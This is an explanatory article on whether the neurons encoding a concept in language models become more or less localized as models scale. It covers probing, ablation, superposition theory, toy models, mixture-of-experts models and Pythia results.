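# Do the neurons that encode a concept become more or less localized as models scale?

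## What does it mean for a concept to be localized in neurons, and how is that measured?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, usually a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which contains thousands to millions of small units called neurons. Some of these, called concept neurons, respond to things a person would recognise. For example, one neuron may be active on French text and inactive elsewhere, and another may be active inside Python code. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, look for concept neurons because a handful of units is easier to find, watch and change than a pattern spread over a whole network.

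The fewer neurons encode a concept, the more localized it is. Scaling could make concepts more or less localized, because a bigger model has room either to give each concept its own neuron or to use more neurons for every concept. Whether localization increases with scale depends on what we count, and first on how we define a neuron.

### From the residual stream to a neuron and back

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting values and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. Attention layers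 move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token separately and contain the neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream.

A single neuron does its work in three steps. It takes the stream at the current token, after a normalisation step has brought the vector to a standard size, and multiplies it entry by entry with a stored list of input weights. The sum of those products is a score, high when the stream points in the direction of the weights. Next, a nonlinear function turns the score into the neuron's activation. The simplest such function, ReLU, keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. Finally the neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. With $x$ for the normalised stream, $b$ for a constant and $\sigma$ for the nonlinear function:

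$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{contribution to the stream} = a \, w_{\text{out}}$$

Training sets the weights and the output vector. After that, only $a$ varies from token to token, so a neuron's output is always a multiple of the same vector.

Most current models use a gated version of this unit, one of several that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced. The most common variant is SwiGLU, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists as standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. A gated neuron has two lists of input weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write its activation, leaving out constants, as

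$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Swish is close to zero for strongly negative scores and close to the score itself for strongly positive ones, so the first factor works as a gate. If the gate score is 4 and the input score is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If the input score is −2 instead, the activation is about −7.9, and the neuron subtracts its output vector. With a gate score of −4 and an input score of 2, the activation is only about −0.14, so the neuron has little effect. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron whose gate responds when the next word is likely to be a verb, while its input weights respond to evidence that the word will be "review". This neuron acts on "review" only where a verb would fit. Positive and negative activations can have different functions, which complicates counting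 a neuron's functions.

The nonlinear step is also the reason to inspect neurons rather than the coordinates of the residual stream. The model's design doesn't favor any particular coordinates for the stream, since one could rotate them all, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get exactly the same outputs. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes that the same rotation must be applied throughout the model, from the embeddings through every layer to the final step that produces predictions. There is therefore no more reason to expect entry 17 of the stream to have a meaning than any other direction. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, each trained from a different random start. Their streams matched well after McCann rotated one onto another, and the rotations themselves looked like random draws.

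Rotating neurons in this way changes what the model computes. Suppose two ReLU neurons have scores of 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, the scores become about 1.41 and 0, ReLU leaves both unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. We can renumber ReLU neurons, or scale up a neuron's input weights and scale down its output vector to compensate, without changing the model's output, but we cannot mix neurons freely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for a set of directions that the architecture singles out in this way. The paper adds that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron tracks a concept, but does not guarantee that it does.

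In practice, the contrast is slightly weaker. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated evidence that the stream's coordinates have some special significance in trained models. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) still gives that explanation.

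Even so, the choice of coordinates strongly affects how localized a computation appears. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for the units behind subject–verb agreement, the difference between "the parents are" and "the parent is". They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used neuron activations than when they used the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, where the contributions of all the neurons are already summed. With an improved search method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. This result covers only the number of neurons, for one point of grammar in one model.

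### Features, and neurons with one job or several

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as a passage being in French. A feature may or may not have its own neuron. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) settle for an interpretable property that most people would recognise.

A monosemantic neuron responds to only one concept, such as Python code, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. In the best-known case, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

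Superposition means representing features as overlapping combinations of neurons or dimensions, so that a model can represent more features than it has of either. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of the phrase "social security". In the early layers they studied, phrases like this have no dedicated neuron. Each is identified by a combination of several polysemantic neurons, which also fire on many other phrases. Some accuracy is lost because one feature's activity looks like faint activity of others, but the model can represent many more phrases than it has neurons.

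Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation for it. A model with fewer features than neurons could still mix several features in one neuron, so its neurons would look polysemantic even though it had enough of them to keep the features separate. A neuron could also look polysemantic because the observer has missed what its inputs have in common. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about password-cracking software and on one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. A researcher who looks only at which inputs activate this neuron will call it polysemantic, but one who looks at its output may not.

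In late 2026, researchers still disagreed about how much of the mixing in real models comes from superposition. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model that made the idea famous. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can also depend on what one accepts as a single concept. A neuron for French nouns encodes a whole concept if the concept is "French noun", but only part of one if the concept is "French".

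### What grows when a model grows

Developers scale a model by adding layers, widening each layer, and usually training on more text. Widening adds both neurons and residual stream dimensions. Pythia-70m has six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. With four neurons per dimension in each layer, it has about 12,000 neurons. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons in each of its 36 layers, or 442,368 in total, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue of that model's neurons. Qwen3-8B has over a hundred times as many parameters as Pythia-70m but only 36 times as many neurons, because each of its neurons also has more weights.

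Differences in training data make it harder to isolate the effect of model size. More text contains more facts and more rare concepts, which have to share the same neurons. The Pythia models were all trained on the same dataset, the Pile, so a difference between a small and a large Pythia model is easier to attribute to size than a difference between models from two developers.

### How researchers find concept neurons

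The method that takes the least compute is to compare activations. Researchers average each neuron's activation over texts with the concept and texts without it, then rank the neurons by the difference. However, a neuron can top the list because it responds to something else that differs between the two sets. If the French texts all come from parliamentary debates and the English ones do not, a neuron for parliamentary language will score well as a French neuron.

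Probing goes a step further. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict, from the model's activations, whether the concept is present. A sparse probe may use at most k neurons to do so. With k = 1, the method finds the single most predictive neuron; raising k shows how much others add. Searching every combination is rarely practical, since one layer of Qwen3-8B already offers 75 million pairs, and Gurnee and colleagues first narrow the field by comparing average activations. They then score a probe by its precision (the fraction of its positive calls that are right), its recall (the fraction of true cases it catches) and the F1 score, which combines them:

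$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Looking at precision and recall separately helps show what a neuron responds to. A neuron with high recall and low precision for French is either polysemantic or responds to something broader, perhaps Romance languages. High precision and low recall suggest that a neuron responds to something narrower, such as French nouns.

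Which neurons a probe selects depends heavily on the examples without the concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of politicians. If a probe is trained to separate politicians' names from other names, it may select a neuron that responds to anything political. If it is trained to separate politicians' names from random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will work nearly as well as one specific to politicians.

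A deeper limit is that a probe can find information that the model may not use. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this in a multilingual version of BERT, an older language model, across nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes such as tense and number. They studied the 768 coordinates of each word's representation rather than MLP neurons, but the same reasoning applies. They ranked the coordinates in three ways, changed the values of the top-ranked ones, and measured how much the model's predictions of the attribute changed. Ranking by the plain difference of averages did not excel at probing, but it was better at picking out coordinates that the model used than the two rankings that came from trained probes. In some cases, one kind of probe did better with randomly chosen coordinates than another kind did with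 its own best ones, so a good score can reflect the probe more than the neurons.

To learn whether neurons cause a behaviour, researchers have to intervene on them. The standard method is ablation, which means switching neurons off to see what changes in the output. Setting an activation to zero is simple but may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Setting it to its average over many texts removes the information with less disturbance. Arora and colleagues ablate everything outside a candidate set of neurons and measure how much of the behaviour remains (faithfulness). They then ablate the set itself and again measure how much remains (completeness, which should be near zero).

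Ablation can still mislead. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. If a neuron supports many abilities, removing it damages the model's French along with the others, which is weak evidence that the neuron is specific to French. A careful experiment therefore ablates groups of neurons as well as single ones, and checks the effect on unrelated behaviour.

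Some researchers push neurons up instead of switching them off. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each neuron of Qwen3-8B up and down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4 percent, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. This is evidence about single-neuron effect, but the strongest pushes were larger than the typical size of the residual stream, so they show what a neuron's output vector can do when amplified rather than what the neuron normally contributes.

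Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one is expensive, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. Attribution methods use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. Multiply that rate by the size of the intended change and the result is a predicted effect, for every neuron at once:

$$\text{predicted effect} \approx \Delta a \times \frac{\partial (\text{output score})}{\partial a}$$

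The shortcut assumes that the rate stays constant over the whole change, which it often does not. McCann tested the shortcut on whole layer blocks in a Pythia-70m model and found almost no correlation between predicted and measured ablation effects (0.05). Averaging the gradient along the path from the baseline activation to the real one, called integrated gradients, raised the correlation to 0.98. This is expected, because integrated gradients must equal the ablation effect apart from numerical error. For individual neurons, Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear stand-ins and needs one backward pass through the model where their integrated gradients took ten. They then ablated the chosen neurons in the original model, because attribution only predicts the effect of ablation.

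### Four measures that can disagree

Suppose a researcher has found the neurons for French in two models and trusts the result. They make up 40 of the small model's 40,000 neurons and 400 of the large model's 2,000,000. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

The number of neurons that encode French has risen tenfold, but their share of the model's neurons has fallen fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.02 percent. French has therefore become less localized by count and more localized by share.

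The single-neuron effect is how much removing one neuron changes a model's behaviour. Suppose the group has 40 neurons in the small model and 400 in the large one, and removing the whole group lowers the score on a French test by 80 points in either model. If all the neurons contribute equally and none can compensate for the loss of another, removing one lowers the score by 2 points in the small model and 0.2 in the large one. But the number of neurons doesn't show how evenly they contribute. One neuron in the large model might account for 20 points and the other 399 for the remaining 60, and then removing that one neuron would have a larger effect than removing any neuron in the small model.

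Selectivity is the degree to which a neuron responds to, or writes, only one thing. It can change independently of the other measures. In the table, half of the strong activations of French neurons in the small model are on material other than French, compared with almost none in the large model.

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 40 neurons | 400 neurons | up tenfold |
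| Share | 0.1% | 0.02% | down fivefold |
| Single-neuron effect, if all contribute equally | 2 points | 0.2 points | down tenfold |
| Selectivity: strong activations that fall on French | 50% | 95% | up |

The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone who has to interpret the neurons by hand cares how many there are, because that determines the workload. Someone who hopes to remove a behaviour by switching off one neuron needs that neuron to have a large effect on the behaviour and to be highly selective for it, or switching it off will also impair other abilities.

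In real models, the number of neurons used can rise while the share falls. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its predictions to stay nearly unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as model size increased, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. These figures cover all the neurons a model uses on a token, not the neurons for any one concept.

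The share of neurons that encode a concept is also ambiguous in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLP blocks. We can divide by the number of neurons in the whole model or only in the blocks that the token reaches, which gives a much larger share for the same neurons.

### The cut-off problem

All the methods above rank or score neurons, but none provides a cutoff for which neurons count as encoding the concept. The researcher has to choose one, and how they choose it can determine the result in advance.

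A method that always labels the top 1 percent of neurons would label 400 in the smaller invented model and 20,000 in the larger one. The share is fixed at 1 percent however French is encoded, and the count rises fiftyfold only because the model is fifty times larger. The labels also become less accurate. Even with a perfect ranking, only 40 of the 400 labelled neurons in the smaller model encode French (one in ten), compared with 400 of the 20,000 in the larger one (one in fifty). An experimenter who averages some property over the labelled neurons could then report that French neurons become weaker or less selective with size, when the change comes from the higher proportion of mislabelled neurons.

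Fixing the number of neurons creates the opposite problem to fixing the share. If the top 100 neurons are labeled in each model, the count cannot change, and the share must fall as models get larger. A study that fixes the share cannot measure how the share changes, but fixed cut-offs are still useful for other questions. Gurnee and colleagues can hold k at 1 and test whether the best single neuron predicts a concept better in a larger model, because accuracy can still vary. One can also ablate the top 1 percent of neurons in two models and compare the damage.

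To compare localization across models, researchers can set a fixed target and find the smallest set of neurons that meets it. The target can be a given F1 score, or a given share of a behaviour that must survive when the other neurons are ablated. The inneratom-ai study allows each model the same 2.9 percent rise in prediction error and measures how many neurons are needed to stay within that limit.

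The choice of target can also change the size of the trend. Suppose 30 of the small model's 40 French neurons, and 100 of the large model's 400, already account for 80 percent of the behaviour. At that target, the count rises a little over threefold and the share falls fifteenfold, whereas with the full sets the count rises tenfold and the share falls fivefold. Arora and colleagues avoid choosing a single target by plotting faithfulness and completeness against the size of the set, from a few units to very many. The safest way to compare two models is to plot these curves for each.

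## Why might a larger model concentrate its concepts, or spread them?

A larger model has more neurons, but it also has more features to represent. If the number of features stayed the same as neurons were added, each feature could eventually have its own neuron, but if it grew as fast as the number of neurons, features would have to share neurons as much as before. Much of the theory depends on which number grows faster, and most of it is based on toy models, networks so small that researchers can choose the features in advance and see where training puts them.

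### When sharing a neuron pays

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of invented features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. Each feature is zero some of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the smallest case, the network must store two features, $a$ and $b$, in a single number, $h$.

The network can reserve $h$ for $a$ and always guess the average value of $b$. Or it can store the difference, $h = a - b$, and read one feature from the positive side and the other from the negative side:

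$$a' = \text{ReLU}(h), \qquad b' = \text{ReLU}(-h)$$

If only $a$ is active, at 0.8, then $h$ is 0.8 and the network correctly returns 0.8 and 0. If only $b$ is active, $h$ is negative and the output is also correct. But if both are active, with $a$ at 0.8 and $b$ at 0.5, then $h$ is 0.3 and the network returns 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5.

Sharing therefore costs something only when the features coincide. If each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, the average squared errors are

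$$\text{reserved: } \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \qquad \text{shared: } \frac{p^2}{3}$$

When features are always active, reserving gives an error of 0.08, compared with 0.33 for sharing. When features are active a tenth of the time, sharing gives about a ninth of the error that reserving does. The two have equal error when features are active 57 percent of the time. Elhage and colleagues saw the same kind of abrupt switch in the networks they trained.

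The stored number in this example has no nonlinear step, so it isn't quite a neuron. In a second experiment, the researchers added that step by giving the network five ReLU neurons for ten features of decreasing importance. They trained 1,000 networks at each setting and kept the best one.

| How often each feature is active | What the five neurons encode |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature each |
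| 20–50% | Three have one feature each; two share three features |
| 15% | Two have one feature each; three share five |
| 12% | One has a single feature; four share six |
| 5–8% | All five share eight features |
| 4% or less | Every feature is a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form ten pairs, so each of the ten features can have its own pair, and each neuron then helps encode four features. Compared with the top row, the number of neurons per feature has risen from one to two, and their share of all neurons from 20 to 40 percent, while each neuron has become less selective, encoding four features instead of one.

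This experiment varies frequency, not model size, but the same reasoning suggests that if the features stay fixed, adding neurons gives them less reason to share. Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature fits this reasoning: a property to which a large enough network reliably dedicates a neuron. They still list it as an open question whether superposition fades, stays constant or grows with scale.

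### What happens when neurons outnumber features

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) varied the number of neurons in networks trained to recover 512 features compressed into 64 numbers. The paper tested each feature alone and called a neuron monosemantic if its strongest response made up more than 99.9 percent of its summed responses to all features.

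The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising as the networks widened, but their fraction peaked in networks with 512 neurons, one for each feature. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had a single monosemantic neuron and five had two, so about half of the neurons were monosemantic and no features remained for the rest. The authors suspect that longer training would have raised the fraction in the largest networks. The fraction measures selectivity across a whole network, while the number of monosemantic neurons per feature had settled at one or, occasionally, two.

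Having enough neurons did not guarantee that they would be monosemantic. Networks with 1,024 neurons each and nearly the same error ranged from mostly polysemantic to mostly monosemantic, depending on the learning rate. Starting the neurons with a negative bias, so that weak inputs failed to activate them, pushed training towards the monosemantic solutions. So a larger language model might have enough neurons to separate its features and still leave them mixed, because nothing in its training favoured separating them.

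Monosemantic neurons also almost disappeared when the average example contained about twice as many active features as the 64 input numbers could keep apart, even though neurons still outnumbered features. Very common features are easy to separate in the ten-feature experiment but hard to separate here, because these networks have to recover them from an input that is already compressed.

Work outside this set-up gives some support to the argument from room. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes work by Kong and colleagues, who split neurons into several sparser ones without adding weights. On logical tasks, the split networks were less polysemantic and more accurate, and the gain was largest where neurons had been most crowded. Splitting the neurons at random worked almost as well, which suggests that the number of neurons mattered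 more than how they were divided.

### Larger models also learn more

All of this assumes a fixed set of features. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network far more features than it could hold, all equally common and important, doubling the network's dimensions doubled the number of features it learned, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same.

Language may well offer such a supply. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn in indivisible pieces called quanta, such as one fact or one algorithm. Models learn the most frequently needed quanta first, and how often the $k$-th quantum is needed follows a power law, $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If each quantum takes $C$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/C$ quanta, and the part of its prediction error that more parameters could remove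 is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$.

Across the six smaller Pythia models tested, $\alpha$ was about 0.083, but the largest model did not follow the trend. With that value, a model with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many quanta, and the rarest of them are needed in text about a twelfth as often as the rarest in the smaller model.

On an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, wider networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and each subtask went from unsolved to solved fairly suddenly. In the Pythia models, most predictions instead improved at several sizes, which Michaud and colleagues explain by supposing that many quanta contribute to each prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts how error falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

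The theory does not fix how many neurons a quantum needs, but it suggests that crowding may get worse with scale, because parameters grow faster than neurons. If the number of quanta grows in proportion to parameters, Qwen3-8B would have to fit roughly three times as many quanta per neuron as Pythia-70m. The quanta that a larger model adds are also the rarest, and rare features are the ones that share neurons in the ten-feature experiment.

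In principle, a network's features can grow in number faster than its neurons. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of simple logical tasks, a network of fixed depth and width $m$ can compute close to $m^2$ features, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the width would then double the neurons and nearly quadruple the features. The proof shows what a designed network could do, and a trained network may not compute nearly as many features.

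### Staying in superposition, with less interference

In the quantization model, a small model lacks the rare features altogether. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that real language models represent the rare features even when small, but with a lot of interference, which decreases as the models grow.

Liu and colleagues used a toy model similar to Elhage and colleagues', with a training setting that controls how many features the network stores. Under weak superposition, a network of width $m$ stores roughly the $m$ most frequent features and drops the others. Its error comes from the dropped features, so the benefit of extra width depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall off. They place theories of discrete skills, including the quantization model, in this regime.

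Under strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the error comes from overlap between their directions. A space of $m$ dimensions has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If far more than $m$ directions are spread as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between any two is about $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the interference. Error in the toy networks fell at close to that rate for three very different distributions of feature frequency. The rate depended strongly on the frequencies again only when a few features dominated.

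Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and studied the token vectors in the final matrix, which converts the residual stream into a score for every token. Every token had a vector of substantial length, and the squared overlaps between vectors fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. At that rate, two token vectors would typically overlap by about 0.044 at width 512 and 0.016 at width 4,096, where 1 means they point the same way. The models' error, after subtracting a part that does not depend on size, fell as $m^{-0.91}$. The theory of how features compete for neurons in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that models remain in superposition as they grow.

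This is decent evidence about tokens but weak evidence about neurons. The vocabularies contain more than fifty thousand tokens and the residual streams have at most a few thousand dimensions, so a model that represents every token must let them overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis does not measure the intermediate layers, where the MLP neurons are. The result concerns interference between directions in the residual stream and is not direct evidence about the number, share or selectivity of concept neurons. Liu and colleagues add that beyond 70 billion parameters developers have mostly added depth, which their argument about width does not cover.

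### When one feature becomes several

Concepts could also appear to spread because of feature splitting, where one coarse feature in a small network becomes two finer ones in a larger network. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, when two features usually occurred together and a network had room for only one, it stored a blend of the two and discarded the difference between them. A network with more room can store both.

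Splitting and diffusion produce similar results when a probe tests for the coarse concept. For example, a small model might have one neuron that is active on all French text and nothing else, while a larger model has four, for French news, fiction, legal text and chat, each covering a quarter of the French in the test set. A one-neuron probe for French scores an F1 of 1 in the small model. In the large model, the best single neuron has no false positives but catches only a quarter of the French, so its F1 is 0.4. Using two neurons raises the score to 0.67, three to 0.86, and all four to 1.

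French has become less localized by count, going from one neuron to four, but no neuron has become less selective. A probe for legal French would show the opposite trend. In the small model, the best neuron for legal French is the general French one, which scores 0.4 because three quarters of what activates it is other French. In the large model, a single neuron scores 1.

Genuine diffusion, in which four neurons each respond weakly to all French text, can produce the same rising curve for the coarse concept. To distinguish diffusion from splitting, a researcher has to check which passages activate each neuron. Split neurons respond to different subsets of the French passages, while diffuse neurons respond to all of them.

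Researchers also use the term "feature splitting" in work on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. An autoencoder can split one of the model's features into several, which Shi and colleagues treat as a failure of the method. Such a split doesn't show whether the model itself has changed with size.

### Spare neurons as copies

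A model with more neurons than it needs might also keep several that do the same job. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which parts of a network perform the same task with independent noise, so averaging $n$ of them makes the error proportional to $1/n$. They think this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task requires. A language model trained on much of the internet probably never has spare capacity.

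Evidence from toy models suggests that neurons encoding the same concept are not just copies of each other. Jermyn and colleagues examined features that had two monosemantic neurons and found that the second did not duplicate the first. Together, the two neurons' activations could be used to distinguish the feature from interference by other features, and then to estimate its strength. Two neurons that track the same concept in a language model may therefore not be redundant, and redundancy in large models remains a hypothesis.

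### Adding experts instead of width

The arguments so far concern dense models, which compute every neuron for every token. A neuron reserved for a rare feature uses as much computation as any other, even though it is almost always inactive. Elhage and colleagues argued that this waste makes it worthwhile for features to share neurons. If a model computed only its active neurons, it could replace one shared neuron with several dedicated ones without using more computation. Mixture-of-experts models partly do this, since they run only a few of their MLP blocks for each token, so Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would have less superposition.

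In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) compared toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. One network was dense, and the others divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and this number fell towards about one as the number of experts increased. Features sent to different experts could no longer interfere with each other. The networks with experts had somewhat higher error than the dense one, though the gap narrowed with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean a lack of overlap between features, so their result doesn't show that each feature had its own neuron.

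*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) comes closer to that question by running sparse probes on real language models. In mixture-of-experts models, a probe limited to one neuron often came close to the best F1 achieved with any number of neurons. Probes on dense models did worse, and the gap between the two designs was largest at one neuron. This is evidence that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are more selective and that fewer of them encode each concept, but the comparison is between designs rather than sizes. If the result holds generally, adding experts and widening a dense model could have opposite effects on how localized concepts are.

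### What each account predicts

Several of these processes can run at once. In another toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained, the most important features had their own neurons while the rest shared. A language model could likewise have a dedicated neuron for French and none for a minor poet. The predictions below are for a single concept that both the small and the large model represent. Some are extrapolations, because the theories' predictions aren't all stated in terms of neurons.

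| If growth mainly brings | Count | Share | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for dedicated neurons | Falls towards one | Falls | Rises |
| More and rarer features | Steady | Falls | Falls on average, as newcomers share neurons |
| Lasting superposition with less interference | Rises with width | Steady | Single neurons stay mixed; the whole pattern becomes easier to read |
| Feature splitting | Rises for the coarse concept | Falls unless the pieces multiply as fast as the neurons | Rises |
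| Redundant copies | Rises | Steady if copies keep pace with neurons | Unchanged |
| More experts | Falls towards one | Falls | Rises |

A falling share fits most explanations in the table, so it alone is weak evidence for any of them. Count and selectivity together are more informative. If both rise, splitting is the most likely explanation, but a rising count with unchanged selectivity suggests copies. Single-neuron effect can also help distinguish the two. If four neurons split French between them, switching one off should damage one kind of French text and leave the others intact. If the four are copies, switching one off should do little damage to any kind.

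## What happens to single-concept neurons across one family of models?

The Pythia models are well suited to checking these predictions because they were trained on the same data, in the same order and for the same number of steps. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used seven of them, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for the first systematic test of how many neurons are needed to represent a concept at each model size. The smallest model has 12,288 neurons and the largest has 524,288, about 43 times as many.

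The probes covered over 100 features in ten categories. Some features describe a whole passage, such as its language, its programming language, or whether it comes from a patent or an email. Others describe single tokens, such as their part of speech, verb tense, or capitalization, whether they are inside a LaTeX formula, or whether they complete a compound like "prime factors". The rest are facts about people named in the text, including their occupation and whether they are alive.

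### Fitting a probe with at most k neurons

Gurnee and colleagues turned every feature into a yes-or-no question and fitted a separate series of probes in each layer of each model. For passage-level features, they averaged each neuron's activation over the passage. After narrowing each layer to 1,024 neurons by difference in average activation, they fitted a logistic regression. If $S$ is the set of neurons in the probe, $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and the $\beta$s are fitted weights, the probe is

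$$P(\text{feature present}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i a_i)}}, \qquad |S| \le k$$

To shrink the set, they kept the neurons with the largest weights, refitted the probe on those alone, and repeated this until one neuron was left. They recorded results for probes on k neurons, from k = 256 down to k = 1, where the probe is a threshold on one neuron's activation. They scored each probe by its F1 on held-out text, took the best layer in each model, and averaged over the features in a category.

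A single neuron was often nearly enough to detect a feature. In a comparison of methods for choosing neurons, with scores averaged over all models and features, the neuron whose average activation differed most between text with and without the feature reached an F1 of 0.832, and the top eight together reached 0.890. One randomly chosen neuron scored 0.573 and eight scored 0.755, so a moderate score is weak evidence that a neuron is related to the concept.

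Not every concept was so localized. Gurnee and colleagues had hoped to find a neuron for falsehood using a set of true and false factual statements. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90 percent in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected signs of an unexpected ending rather than falsehood.

### Which concepts need fewer neurons in larger models

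On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach the same F1, so concepts became more localized by neuron count. Most of the change came from programming languages and facts about people. Parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number of neurons at every size, and some of the simplest plain-text features needed the fewest neurons in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the pattern partly by the quantization model, in which larger models also learn rarer features. Even the smallest model has learned parts of speech, but only the larger ones have a good neuron for a person's occupation. Feature splitting can instead make a concept less localized as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet.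 A probe for all capitals then needs several neurons instead of one.

Their probes for athletes show how hard it is to tell such cases apart. A feature like "is an athlete" could have its own neuron, or it could be the combined output of neurons for separate sports. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to the names of footballers, baseball players and other athletes. But the neurons' average activations for every token in the vocabulary showed that most responded to anything about the sport, and that the ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

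The average trend could also arise because larger models give the probe more neurons to choose from. Pythia-70M has six layers of 2,048 neurons each, about twelve thousand in total, while Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 16,384, about half a million. The best neuron in the larger set will tend to beat the best in the smaller one even if the typical neuron is no more selective. This doesn't invalidate the result, since the chosen neuron still has to work on held-out text, but the result applies only to the best neuron for each concept.

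A single neuron may also score higher in a larger model because that model recognises the fact better overall. If the F1 for a fact rises from 0.6 to 0.8 at k = 1 and from 0.7 to 0.9 at k = 256, the score has improved at both sizes, but the fact is no more concentrated in one neuron. A fairer measure of localization is how close one neuron comes to the best score that any number of neurons can reach in the same model.

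A neuron can also score highly without being selective. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in running text because it also fired on section headings. The test set had few headings, so these false positives barely lowered the F1.

### One French neuron at two sizes

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated individual neurons, setting them to zero, and measured how much the model's loss (its prediction error) rose. Ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent on average in the 70M model and by 0.2 percent in the 6.9B model. The loss on text in other languages barely changed.

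French became about forty times less localized when measured by the effect of a single neuron, although concepts in the same family of models became more localized on average when measured by neuron count.

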